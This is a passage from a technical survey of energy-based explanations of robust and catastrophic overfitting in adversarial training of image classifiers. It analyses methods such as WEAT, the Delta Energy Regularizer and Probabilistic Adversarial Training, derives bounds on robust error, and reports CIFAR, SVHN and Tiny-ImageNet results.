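In 2025 Mirza and colleagues suspected that this effect explained part of the gain from weighting methods, including their own. To test this, they trained on PGD images with fixed weights unrelated to energy (0.1 for misclassified images and 0.00001 for correctly classified ones). In one version they divided the weighted loss by the number of images, which leaves the loss small. In the other they divided it by the sum of the weights, which cancels any factor common to all the weights.

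| Weights | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: PGD | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (standard adversarial training) | 49.03% | 45.37% | 23.89% | 20.99% |
| Fixed, normalised | 54.98% | 38.23% | 22.62% | 18.42% |
| Fixed, not normalised | 53.72% | 43.79% | 31.91% | 17.00% |

On CIFAR-100, the unnormalised weights raised accuracy under PGD by eight points, and normalising them removed the entire gain. Both versions reduced accuracy under AutoAttack, so the improvement under PGD was not a general gain in robustness. The suspected reason for the drop is that, with the weights applied, correctly classified images contribute almost nothing to the loss, which leaves the classifier exposed to targeted attacks.

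Mirza and colleagues therefore used normalised weights when they tested WEAT-ADV again. Its advantage over TRADES under AutoAttack changed as follows.

| Data set | Advantage in 2024 | Advantage in 2025, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.34 | −0.03 |
| SVHN | +1.47 | +1.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +1.21 | +0.13 |

The gains have almost disappeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the two data sets on which WEAT had reportedly beaten the state of the art. Other settings may have changed between the papers, so normalisation may not explain the whole difference. The gain on SVHN remains, but the TRADES results there had a standard deviation of 1.10 points across runs. WEAT-ADV still differs from TRADES in where it applies the cross-entropy, so the remaining gains may not come from the energy weights.

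Loss scaling could itself affect robustness by shrinking energy gaps, since stronger weight decay tends to keep logits small and smaller logits mean smaller gaps. Running WEAT-ADV with a constant weight equal to the average energy weight would show how much the ranking by energy adds.

### The Delta Energy Regularizer

The Delta Energy Regularizer (DER) is a more direct test because it penalises the change in energy itself. Write G for the energy gap and J for the rise in joint energy under attack. The penalty is

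D = max( √(G² + J²) − γ, 0 )

where γ is a tolerance, usually 0.2, below which changes go unpunished. In multi-step training the total loss is L(x\*,y) + βD. In one-step training the penalty applies only to abnormal adversarial examples, those whose loss the attack has lowered.

DER controls more than the energy gap, as a little algebra shows:

G² + J² = ½(G + J)² + ½(J − G)²

The sum G + J is the rise in loss and depends only on the class probabilities, while the difference J − G also depends on the overall level of the logits, which the probabilities don't determine. DER therefore combines an ordinary constraint that predictions be consistent with a constraint specific to energy.

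On the images that matter most in robust overfitting, most of D comes from J − G, the part specific to energy. In the earlier example, the fitted image's logits change from (12, 1, 0) to (9, 2, 0), so J = 3 and G = −2.999. This gives a D of 4.04, nearly all of it from J − G, whereas TRADES barely penalises the image. A network can also lower D by shrinking all its logits, since D scales with them, although the cross-entropy counteracts this.

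### DER and robust overfitting

Mirza and colleagues began with standard adversarial training and added DER only in the final epochs, preferably from when robust overfitting starts. The results below are for a ResNet-18 at the last checkpoint, averaged over three runs.

| Data set | Clean: standard | Clean: DER | AutoAttack: standard | AutoAttack: DER | AutoAttack: TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
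| CIFAR-10 | 85.17% | 82.57% | 44.47% | 47.91% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.49% | 54.47% | 20.81% | 24.38% | 24.09% |
| SVHN | 93.22% | 90.68% | 44.87% | 47.31% | 48.13% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.38% | 46.62% | 16.23% | 17.76% | 16.95% |

DER improves on standard adversarial training on all four datasets, by 1.5 to 3.6 points under AutoAttack. It does better than TRADES on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet but worse on the other two. Its gains under PGD are much larger, reaching 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, so a comparison using only PGD would overstate its value.

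The late decline in robustness also nearly vanishes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell by 0.07 points from the best checkpoint to the last, compared with 1.96 for standard adversarial training. On a longer schedule of 200 epochs, which is a harder test, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.35% to 47.56% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 26.3% on CIFAR-100. These are all test figures, so they show that robustness on new data improved but not how much the robust generalisation gap shrank.

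DER's clearest drawback is that it lowers clean accuracy, by between 2.5 and 4.8 points at the last checkpoint. Raising β from 4 to 8 on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy from 83.58% to 82.11% and raised accuracy under APGD from 52.86% to 54.24%. The tolerance γ reduces this trade-off. With β = 4, setting γ to 0.2 instead of zero raised clean accuracy by 2.27 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.28 points. DER also needs the logits of the clean image, which adds a forward and backward pass to each update, and a developer has to choose β and the starting epoch for each data set.

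### DER and catastrophic overfitting

Models that fail completely under one-step training become moderately robust when DER is added. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack after 50 epochs (30 for SVHN) with a budget of 8/255. N-FGSM uses stronger random noise than RS-FGSM and does not clip the result back to the budget.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
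| RS-FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM with DER | 42.88% | 21.29% | 32.51% | 14.28% |
| N-FGSM | 44.57% | 22.64% | 36.15% | 17.94% |
| N-FGSM with DER | 44.60% | 23.07% | 39.48% | 17.51% |

DER prevented the collapse of RS-FGSM on every data set. Lin and colleagues' regulariser, which also targets abnormal examples, did so on three but failed on SVHN. However, N-FGSM prevented the collapse by adding extra noise, without using energy, and gave better results than RS-FGSM with DER on all four data sets. Adding DER to N-FGSM made a clear difference only on SVHN.

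The evidence for DER is somewhat stronger at larger perturbation budgets. At 32/255 on CIFAR-100, N-FGSM's accuracy under PGD collapsed to 0%, while N-FGSM with DER kept 4.63% and multi-step training reached 7.39%. The loss in clean accuracy can also be much larger. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, RS-FGSM with DER reached 22.32% under PGD, but its clean accuracy was 49.79%, compared with 66.54% for the collapsed RS-FGSM model.

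### Is energy the right quantity to penalise?

Mirza and colleagues also replaced DER with two other penalties while keeping the PGD attack. One is the squared difference between the clean and attacked logits, summed over all classes. The other is the KL divergence between the two predictions. The table gives results for the best checkpoints.

| Added penalty | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: PGD | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
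|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.03% | 45.37% | 23.89% | 20.99% |
| DER | 55.02% | 47.67% | 30.47% | 24.50% |
| Squared logit difference | 53.90% | 48.35% | 28.48% | 24.81% |
| KL divergence | 53.25% | 47.72% | 28.72% | 24.16% |

DER does best under PGD but not under AutoAttack, where all three penalties are within 0.7 points of one another. The KL penalty brings nearly the same gain as DER, even though it depends only on class probabilities and so ignores the overall level of the logits. The simplest explanation is that a classifier benefits from giving similar outputs on clean and attacked images, however the penalty measures similarity. Training separately with the two parts of DER, the rise in loss and J − G, would be a better test of this.

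A small energy gap is also not enough for robustness. MAIL-AT, a method that gives more weight to images close to the decision boundary, kept the gap near zero and stopped robust overfitting under PGD. But under AutoAttack, its best CIFAR-10 checkpoint reached 42.60% accuracy, below the 45.37% of standard adversarial training, and it was also worse on the other three data sets. Mirza and colleagues contrast MAIL-AT, which removes both extreme margins and large energy gaps, with DER, which shrinks the gaps but leaves the margins of correctly classified images largely unchanged. They therefore credit the smaller gaps for DER's robustness. MAIL-AT's lower robustness under AutoAttack, despite its small gap, weakens that inference.

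### The size of the gains

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 collection of leaderboard results classifies 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack. It is a very large residual network trained with synthetic images, and a step called MeanSparse filters small variations out of its features after training. DER improves on standard adversarial training by about three points on CIFAR-10, and WEAT-ADV improves on TRADES by less than half a point.

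WEAT and DER use a small network and no extra data, so it is fairer to compare them with other methods at that scale. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and 27.15% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are higher than the best results for WEAT and DER, although Pan trained with a one-step attack, which takes less compute. EB-JDAT is far more robust, but it used a larger network, and its energy terms contribute little of its robustness.

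### Cross-class features

If similar outputs are what matters, other theories may better explain why the outputs diverge. Wei and colleagues attribute both kinds of overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share. For example, wheels help a classifier tell cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the truck logit on a picture of a car. Once the training loss is small, this unwanted logit causes much of the remaining loss, and training can reduce it by making the classifier rely less on wheels.

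To measure this, they multiply each last-layer feature by its weight for a class and average the products over attacked test images of that class. They then compute the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors for every pair of classes and add up the positive values. A higher total means the classifier relies more on shared features.

| Training budget | Score at best checkpoint | Score at last checkpoint | Robust accuracy at best | Robust accuracy at last |
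|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

After catastrophic overfitting in one-step training, the score was only 2.1. The theory also explains why robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation budget grows to 8/255 and milder beyond that, which the energy view does not explain. With very large budgets, the network never learns many shared features, so it has fewer to lose.

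Wei and colleagues support the theory with a linear model of three classes, in which each class has its own feature and each pair of classes shares one. Above a certain perturbation budget, minimising the robust loss sets the weight of the shared features to zero, even though a positive weight would make the classifier more robust. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the true class to the others, raises that budget. However, the proof averages the loss over the whole data distribution instead of a finite training set. Dropping the shared features would therefore hurt both training and test images, whereas in robust overfitting the robust error on training images keeps falling. Wei and colleagues explain this difference by adding that the network memorises its training examples.

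Unlike the energy account, this theory makes predictions about particular classes. Late in training, new errors should fall mostly between classes that share features. Soft labels should help most when they reflect real similarities between classes. Results from knowledge distillation, in which a second network supplies the soft labels, fit this theory because the score hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints.

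One experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. It would train one network on a teacher's soft labels, and another on the same labels with the wrong-class probabilities reassigned in a fixed way, so that trucks, say, resemble frogs instead of cars. Both sets of labels discourage extreme confidence equally, so they should affect the energies similarly. If only the original labels prevent robust overfitting, shared features matter beyond their effect on energy. A quicker check would be to compute the similarity score for a network trained with DER. A low score alongside sustained robustness would count against the cross-class theory.

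### Concentrated gradients

In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) study only one-step training. The one-step attack FGSM moves every pixel value by ε, however small its gradient. If the gradient is concentrated in a few pixel values, most of the perturbation goes to pixel values with small gradients. They propose that catastrophic overfitting occurs when gradients are this concentrated and the attack is under an ℓ∞ constraint.

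Their measure of concentration comes from physics, where the participation ratio describes how widely an electron is spread out:

PR₁ = (‖∇L‖₁ / ‖∇L‖₂)²

The norm in the numerator is the sum of the absolute values, and the norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of squares. PR₁ is 1 if the gradient is nonzero for only one pixel value, and d, the number of pixel values, if it has the same magnitude for all of them. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/d). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a PR₁ of 307 gives an angle of about 72 degrees. The entropy gap in the paper's title is another measure of how concentrated the gradient is.

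The proposed remedy replaces FGSM with

δ = ε · sign(∇L) · ( |∇L| / ‖∇L‖_q )^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

With p = 2, the step points along the gradient, and as p grows, it approaches FGSM. In experiments with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, p values of 32 or more delayed the collapse but did not remove the risk. Lower values prevented it but gave less robustness. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore adjust p during training, lowering it when the gradient is concentrated.

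Changing p also changes the strength of the attack. At ε = 8/255, the FGSM step has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, while the p = 2 step has a length of 0.031. One-step training is more prone to collapse with large perturbations, so the smaller steps may explain part of the benefit. Rescaling the steps to equal length would remove this confound.

The energy account does not predict that the norm matters or that concentrated gradients precede a collapse. DER's success in one-step training does not show which account is right, because holding the energies steady may also spread the gradient more evenly. A developer could test this by recording PR₁ during RS-FGSM training with and without DER. If DER prevents the collapse while the gradients stay concentrated, concentration is not a sufficient cause. If the collapse instead follows a fall in PR₁ even when the energy gap stays small, the gradient theory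 gains support. The gradient theory does not explain robust overfitting in multi-step training.

### Weight drift

Pan examines the network's weights to find the cause of catastrophic overfitting. In the main experiment, Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the weights and their running average every 100 updates. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero. The network with averaged weights stayed robust throughout, with 44–46% accuracy under PGD.

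Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their average to their current values, repeating the training attack at each point. Along the paths that ended after the collapse, the networks lost 69–77% of their robustness, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to prevent or reverse the collapse. Pan's remedy checks accuracy under PGD on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their average when that accuracy drops too far. The underlying training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the resets and in none with them.

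The explanation assumes that the weights drift in no consistent direction, so averaging cancels the drift. According to Pan, this assumption fails for plain FGSM, where the average eventually drifts with the weights and resetting does not work. The evidence for the flat path and the evidence for the remedy therefore come from different training methods.

In Pan's results, half the runs collapsed even though the underlying method already penalises the squared difference between clean and attacked logits. This penalty also limits the energy gap, because the marginal energy cannot change by more than the largest change in any logit. However, the penalty is computed only on one-step attacks. Once their direction has nothing in common with PGD's, the gap may be small for the training attack but large for PGD. DER has the same limitation in one-step training.

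The drift theory predicts that averaged weights stay robust and that a reset restores robustness without any change to the loss function. The energy account predicts neither. Measuring DER's penalty along Pan's straight-line paths would allow a direct comparison of the two. If the penalty rises towards the collapsed weights while the cross-entropy stays flat, the penalty supplies the corrective force that ordinary training lacks, and the theories are compatible. If the penalty is as flat as the cross-entropy, DER must prevent the collapse in some other way.

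## What can be proved from the energies of clean and attacked inputs?

The energy gap alone cannot prove that a classifier withstands an attack, because an attack can change the prediction without changing the marginal energy. The joint and marginal energies together determine the loss, and a small enough loss guarantees a correct prediction. This gives a loose upper bound on robust error. Some published theorems concern random perturbations, or how the loss varies near an input, rather than the worst allowed perturbation.

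### Limits on the energy gap

The inequalities below are derived here from the earlier definitions, except where a source is named. As before, G is the energy gap E(x) − E(x\*) and J is the rise in joint energy under attack. The change in the logit of class k is dₖ = f(x\*,k) − f(x,k). By the loss identity, the rise in loss equals J + G exactly for any pair of inputs.

The gap always lies between the smallest and the largest change in any logit:

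min dₖ ≤ G ≤ max dₖ

If every logit rises by at most a, every exponential in the sum grows by a factor of at most exp(a), so the logarithm of the sum rises by at most a. The same argument gives the lower limit. The gap is therefore at most the largest change in any logit, both taken in absolute value. In the three-class example from the first section, the logits change by −2, +4 and 0, from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 5, 0), and the gap of 0.989 lies between −2 and 4.

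Averages give tighter limits. Mirza and colleagues' identity for the TRADES divergence expresses the KL divergence from the clean to the attacked prediction as G minus the average of dₖ under the clean prediction. A KL divergence is never negative, so G is at least that average. Exchanging the clean and attacked inputs gives an upper limit in the same way:

Σₖ p(k|x) dₖ ≤ G ≤ Σₖ p(k|x\*) dₖ

Each dₖ also equals E(x,k) − E(x\*,k), the fall in the joint energy of class k. In the example, the limits are −1.69 and 3.69.

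The two limits differ by the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which is 2.675 + 2.703 = 5.378 here. The interval therefore narrows as the clean and attacked predictions approach each other. When the predictions are identical, both limits equal the common shift in the logits, which the predictions do not determine.

All these limits apply to one image and one attacked version of it. Anyone with the logits of both can compute them.

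### Why a small gap does not imply robustness

The marginal energy treats all classes alike, so exchanging two logits leaves it unchanged. If the first class is correct and an attack changes the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (1, 4, 0), the prediction flips but the energy gap is zero. The table gives three other cases, also with the first class correct.

| Clean logits | Attacked logits | Energy gap G | Rise in joint energy J | Loss after attack | Prediction after attack |
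|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | (1, 4, 0) | 0 | +3 | 3.066 | Wrong |
| (4, 1, 0) | (4, 5, 0) | +1.252 | 0 | 1.318 | Wrong |
| (1, 0.9, 0.9) | (1, 1.5, −0.83) | 0.000 | 0 | 1.033 | Wrong |
| (4, 1, 0) | (8, 1, 0) | +3.935 | −4 | 0.001 | Correct |

The last row is the converse of the first, with a large gap and a prediction that stays correct.

In the second row, the logit of the true class stays the same and another class's logit rises above it. A loss term that reduces the difference in joint energy between clean and attacked images, such as the one in Jiang and colleagues' EB-JDAT, would be zero here. EB-JDAT also uses a robust cross-entropy, which penalises the loss on attacked images directly.

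In the third row, the prediction changes even though both energies and the loss stay the same. This can happen because the classifier gave the true class of the clean image a probability of only 0.356. The attack leaves that probability unchanged and concentrates the rest on one other class.

No such rearrangement can succeed when the true class has a probability above one half, because no other class can then have a larger one. A probability of one half corresponds to a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. An attacked image therefore keeps its correct label whenever

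L(x,y) + J + G < log 2

For the clean logits (4, 1, 0), whose loss is 0.066, the label is safe as long as J + G stays below 0.627.

This condition gives the Delta Energy Regularizer (DER) a modest guarantee. DER penalises √(G² + J²) above a tolerance, usually 0.2. With that tolerance, a zero penalty means J + G is at most 0.2 × √2, or 0.283. Any image with a clean loss below 0.410 (a true-class probability above about 0.66) then keeps its correct label under the attack that produced x\*. A different attack may still change the label, and the penalty may be above zero on new images even if it is zero on the training images.

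*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves a condition on the logits themselves, for a student network that learns from a teacher network. The teacher's margin is the amount by which its logit for the true class exceeds its largest other logit on the clean image. If each of the student's logits on the attacked image differs from the teacher's corresponding logit on the clean image by less than half this margin, the student classifies the attacked image correctly. This is because, if the largest difference is a, the student's true logit is at most a below the teacher's and each other logit is at most a above, so the margin shrinks by at most 2a and stays positive.

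The same proof works when comparing a single network's logits on clean and attacked inputs. With clean logits of (4, 1, 0), the margin is 3, so an attack must change some logit by at least 1.5 to succeed. Small changes in all the logits therefore guarantee a small energy gap and, if the image's margin is large enough, an unchanged prediction. But the energy gap can be small even when the logits change a lot, as in the first row of the table, where the gap is zero although two logits changed by 3.

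Each of these conditions covers a single attacked image. A proof that one of them holds for every allowed perturbation would be a certificate.

### An upper bound on robust error

The log 2 threshold also yields a bound for a whole set of images. Whenever the classifier mislabels an input, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2. Dividing the loss by log 2 therefore gives a number that is at least 1 for every error and never negative otherwise. Taking the worst allowed input x′ for each image and averaging gives

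robust error ≤ (1/log 2) × average over (x,y) of max [E(x′,y) − E(x′)]

where the maximum covers all x′ within the threat model.

The inequality bounds robust error on whichever data the average is taken over, either the training images or the distribution that produces new images. The derivation does not link these two averages, so a low worst-case loss in training proves nothing about robust error on new images without a further argument, such as a sample-size bound.

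PGD only approximates the maximum on the right-hand side, so the average PGD loss divided by log 2 bounds the error rate under that PGD attack, but not the true robust error.

The bound is also loose. A single misclassified image can count as several errors: the attacked image in the three-class example has a loss of 3.055 and contributes 4.4. Capping each contribution at 1 keeps the bound valid and removes this problem. Correctly classified images with low confidence add to the total as well. Let m be the margin of the true class, negative when the prediction is wrong. With K classes,

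log(1 + e^(−m)) ≤ L(x,y) ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m))

The lower limit applies when only one rival matters, and the upper limit applies when all the rivals are equally strong. With ten classes, an image with a margin just above zero is classified correctly but can have a loss of almost log 10, or 2.30. Without the cap, such an image could count as more than three errors. Once the average worst-case loss exceeds 0.693, the uncapped bound is above 100% and is uninformative.

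The inequality explains why reducing the robust loss tends to reduce robust error, but energy adds nothing to the explanation, because the energies appear only as the difference E(x′,y) − E(x′), which is the cross-entropy. One can bring in the energy gap by writing the worst-case loss as the clean loss plus the largest value of J + G. A training method that limits only G does not limit this bound, because J can still be large.

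### Variation of the loss near an input

Zhang, Huang and Xu (2022), in *Re-Thinking Model Robustness from Stability*, prove a robustness result for a quantity that they also call energy. It is not an energy in the Boltzmann sense and does not define a density over inputs. It measures the total variation of the loss in the neighbourhood of an image, by adding up the steepness of the loss over the whole neighbourhood:

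V(x) = ∫ ‖∇L(x′,y)‖ dx′, over all x′ within ε of x

Since ∇L(x′,y) = ∇E(x′,y) − ∇E(x′), V(x) depends on the difference between the gradients of the joint and marginal energies. Adding g(x) to every logit changes both gradients equally, so V(x) depends only on the predictions. In that respect, it is a sounder measure than the energy gap.

The result relies on the fact that a loss which does not vary near an image cannot rise under attack. If V(x) is zero, the loss of an ordinary continuous network is constant throughout the neighbourhood, so an image with a clean loss below log 2 keeps its correct label everywhere in it. An earlier version of the theory, *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), uses the same threshold and states its guarantee for almost every point in the neighbourhood.

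A small positive value of V(x) is much weaker evidence than zero, because V(x) is an integral and an attacker needs only one point. Suppose the loss is flat except for a cone-shaped spike of height h and radius ρ. The slope inside the spike is h/ρ, and the spike fills a volume proportional to ρ^d in a space of d dimensions, so it adds an amount proportional to hρ^(d−1) to V(x). For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so halving the radius divides the spike's contribution by 2^3071 without lowering its peak. PGD follows the gradient uphill and may find such a spike even when the spike's contribution to V(x) is negligible. Ruling out spikes requires an additional assumption, such as an upper limit on the slope of the loss.

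Zhang, Huang and Xu also argue that adversarial training tends to minimise only a lower bound on V(x). They say the same of virtual adversarial training, which perturbs inputs to change the model's own predictions and needs no labels. A small lower bound does not imply that V(x) is small, so this is a fair criticism of both methods as ways to control V(x), but not as ways to control the worst-case loss, which standard adversarial training targets.

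The proposed method does not minimise V(x) exactly either. The 2019 version replaces the integral with a surrogate that is easier to optimise, and it does not compute V(x) for a trained network. The robustness guarantee concerns the neighbourhood of one input and involves V(x), whose value is therefore unknown in practice.

In their 2022 paper, Zhang, Huang and Xu prove that minimising their energy gives a better generalisation bound than adversarial training does. A better bound does not guarantee a lower error, because the true error can be far below either bound. They also report that their method did best in their comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. These results support the training method but do not test how tight the bound is.

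### Energy and the margin between logits

In *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026) use the marginal energy itself. They study classifiers for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, and ask why a test graph very similar to the training graphs sometimes receives a different label. They define an input's local robust radius as the largest distance within which no perturbation changes the prediction. Because the radius takes a lot of computation to find, they propose using energy instead and argue that energy always falls as the radius grows.

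Their argument starts from a correct inequality. Let T be the largest logit and m the amount by which it exceeds the second largest. With K classes,

−T − log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) ≤ E(x) ≤ −T

The top class contributes exp(T) to the sum inside the energy, and each other class contributes at most exp(T − m). The inequality holds for any input, clean or attacked, and requires only the logits.

With the top logit fixed, the lower limit on the energy rises as the margin m widens, because e^(−m) shrinks and the logarithm shrinks with it. Qiu and colleagues claim the opposite in their next step. The energy itself can also rise. For example, the logits (4, 3, 0) have a margin of 1 and an energy of −4.33, while (4, 0, 0) have a margin of 4 and an energy of −4.04. Lowering any other logit while the top one stays fixed reduces the sum and so always raises the energy.

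The two-class case in the same proof is correct, but it does not keep the top logit fixed. Qiu and colleagues centre the logits at (m/2, −m/2), so as the margin m grows, the top logit rises and the energy −log(e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2)) falls. With three classes, the claim fails even when the logits are centred. For example, the logits (2, 0, −2) and (2, −1, −1) both sum to zero, but the first set has a margin of 2 and an energy of −2.14, while the second has a margin of 3 and a higher energy of −2.09.

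The proof also allows subtracting the top logit from all the logits, on the grounds that this shifts the energy by a constant. But the top logit differs between inputs, so the shift does too. After the subtraction, the energy equals the logarithm of the highest softmax probability, so it rises with confidence instead of falling.

Even if energy tracked the margin perfectly, it could still rank inputs incorrectly by radius, because the radius also depends on how quickly the margin changes with the input. Qiu and colleagues approximate the radius by dividing the margin by the length of its gradient, which assumes that the margin changes linearly with the input. An input with a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 6 then has an estimated radius of 0.5, while one with a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1 has an estimated radius of 1, so the input with the larger margin is less robust.

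Applied to a clean image and its attacked version, the correct inequality implies that the energy gap equals the change in the largest logit, with an error of at most log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)), where m is now the smaller of the two margins. With ten classes and both margins at 5 or more, the error is below 0.06. So when both images are confidently classified, a positive gap means little more than that the largest logit is higher after the attack, whichever class it belongs to.

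The training method built on this theory resembles DER. It follows the energy gradient uphill to create unfamiliar internal representations, then penalises the squared difference between their energies and those of real ones. It also includes a cross-entropy term. Qiu and colleagues report the best result in 12 of 13 comparisons on shifted graph data, with an accuracy gain of up to 24.5% over ordinary training. These comparisons test changes in the data, such as larger graphs, not deliberate attacks. The results also do not depend on the theorem, because the cross-entropy term trains the classifier directly on the altered representations.

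### The chance that a random perturbation succeeds

Probabilistic robustness is weaker than worst-case robustness and easier to bound. It is the probability that the classifier still gives the correct label when a perturbation is drawn from a chosen distribution around the image, whereas worst-case robustness requires the correct label under every allowed perturbation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe probabilistic robustness as more practical, since many applications only need to keep the risk of an error below an acceptable level.

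Adversarial and probabilistic robustness can differ greatly. If no perturbation in the threat model succeeds, probabilistic robustness is 100% for any distribution over those perturbations. But high probabilistic robustness doesn't guarantee that every perturbation fails, because the successful ones may occupy a region so small that random sampling almost never finds them, even though an attack finds them easily.

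Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a lower bound on probabilistic robustness from an explicit energy for attacked images:

c₁‖x′ − x‖² − c₂L(x′,y)

The energy is low when x′ is close to the clean image and has a high loss, so successful attacks are low-energy states. The corresponding density is proportional to the product of two others. One of them, p_dis, favours inputs near the clean image. The other, p_vic, is proportional to exp(c₂L(x′,y)) and favours inputs with a high loss. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir reason that pushing these two densities apart should make adversarial examples rarer. Their theorem makes this precise:

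PR ≥ 1 − [log Z_vic − H(p_dis) − KL(p_dis‖p_vic)] / γ\*

Here PR is probabilistic robustness under p_dis, Z_vic is the normalising constant of p_vic, and H is the entropy of p_dis, which does not depend on the classifier. The constant γ\* is the smallest value of c₂L among misclassified inputs, and the theorem assumes it is positive.

The proof uses the average scaled loss over random perturbations. If a fraction q of these perturbations causes errors, and each error has a scaled loss of at least γ\*, the average is at least qγ\*, so q is at most the average divided by γ\*. Expanding the KL divergence shows that the expression in square brackets equals this average, as the paper's appendix confirms. The normalising constant and the entropy cancel, and so does c₂, because it scales both the average and γ\*.

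The log 2 threshold simplifies the bound further. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2, so the assumption about γ\* always holds, and

PR ≥ 1 − (average loss under random perturbations) / log 2

This is the earlier bound on robust error with the worst-case loss replaced by an average. To guarantee that 80% of random perturbations fail, the average loss must be at most 0.139. The energy formulation motivates the theorem, but the bound depends only on the cross-entropy.

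The theorem covers one image. A corollary averages it over the data distribution, so it applies to new data if the average loss on that distribution is known, but it does not bound the difference between training and new data. The average is easy to estimate by sampling, unlike the worst-case version, but Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir do not report the value of their bound. They measure probabilistic robustness directly, with 100 random perturbations per image.

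### What Probabilistic Adversarial Training optimises

Taken literally, maximising the bound means minimising the average loss on randomly perturbed images, which does not require adversarial training. The objective is much like the training with Gaussian noise that Zhu and colleagues used to study image generation. The algorithm uses attacks only to estimate the gradient. It generates attacked images, which tend to have high losses, and weights each one in proportion to exp(−c₂L) to correct for this bias. With many exact samples, the estimate converges to the gradient for random perturbations.

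The practical algorithm departs from this. It creates one attacked version of each image in a batch, and weights with c₂ = 0.42 would nearly eliminate the influence of difficult images. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir therefore use c₂ = 0.001. An image with a loss of 10 then receives 99% of the weight of an image with zero loss, so the method is close to unweighted adversarial training.

Their appendix shows that this version minimises a different quantity, (1/λ) log of the average of exp(λL), with λ = 0.419. This quantity gives high losses more weight than a plain average does. It is also never smaller than the plain average, so it can replace the average loss in the bound, which stays valid but becomes looser.

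This analysis assumes exact samples from the attack density, but the actual sampler is far from exact. At its step size of 0.3, Langevin dynamics requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.77. The sampler adds noise of only 0.001, so sampling is nearly plain gradient descent, as in the training of joint energy-based models. The density p_dis in training is also much wider than the perturbations in the tests. With c₁ = 0.3, changing a pixel value from black to white is 74% as likely under p_dis as leaving it alone, whereas the tests use perturbation scales of 0.1 to 0.2. The theorem is correct for any choice of p_dis, but it does not explain the results of this training procedure.

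The next table gives those results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PGD accuracy is for 20 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | PR at scale 0.1 | PR at scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| FGSM | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| Standard adversarial | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
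| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

The classifier trained with FGSM withstands nearly 89% of random perturbations at the smaller scale but almost no PGD attacks, so probabilistic robustness can be a poor guide to robustness against attacks. Compared with standard adversarial training, probabilistic adversarial training gains 3.6 points of probabilistic robustness at the larger scale but loses 13.3 points under PGD. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir present this as the intended trade-off, since the weights reduce the influence of extreme attacks.

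The weights can hardly explain the loss of worst-case robustness, because they are nearly uniform. Removing them left PGD accuracy at 32.15%, so the loss comes from the way the algorithm generates attacked images. The weights' effect on probabilistic robustness is inconsistent. At the larger scale on CIFAR-100, they raised it from 63.98% to 67.12% for a wide residual network but lowered it slightly, from 59.83% to 59.78%, for a ResNet-18. The paper gives one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so some of these differences may be variation between runs.

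Ordinary adversarial training already provides most of the probabilistic robustness in the table. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found further support for this in a larger comparison of 229 models on seven data sets. In most cases, adversarial training gave better worst-case and probabilistic robustness than methods designed for probabilistic robustness. The specialised methods had higher clean accuracy and a smaller difference between training and test performance. A classifier's probabilistic robustness can therefore generalise well even if the classifier still fails under attack.

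## How do energy bounds compare with other theory of robust generalisation?

An energy bound applies only to the images whose energies enter it, so small energy changes on the training set prove nothing about new images. To connect training images to new ones, a generalisation bound needs the number of training examples, a measure of how flexible the classifier is, and a probability that the bound holds, none of which appear in an energy identity.

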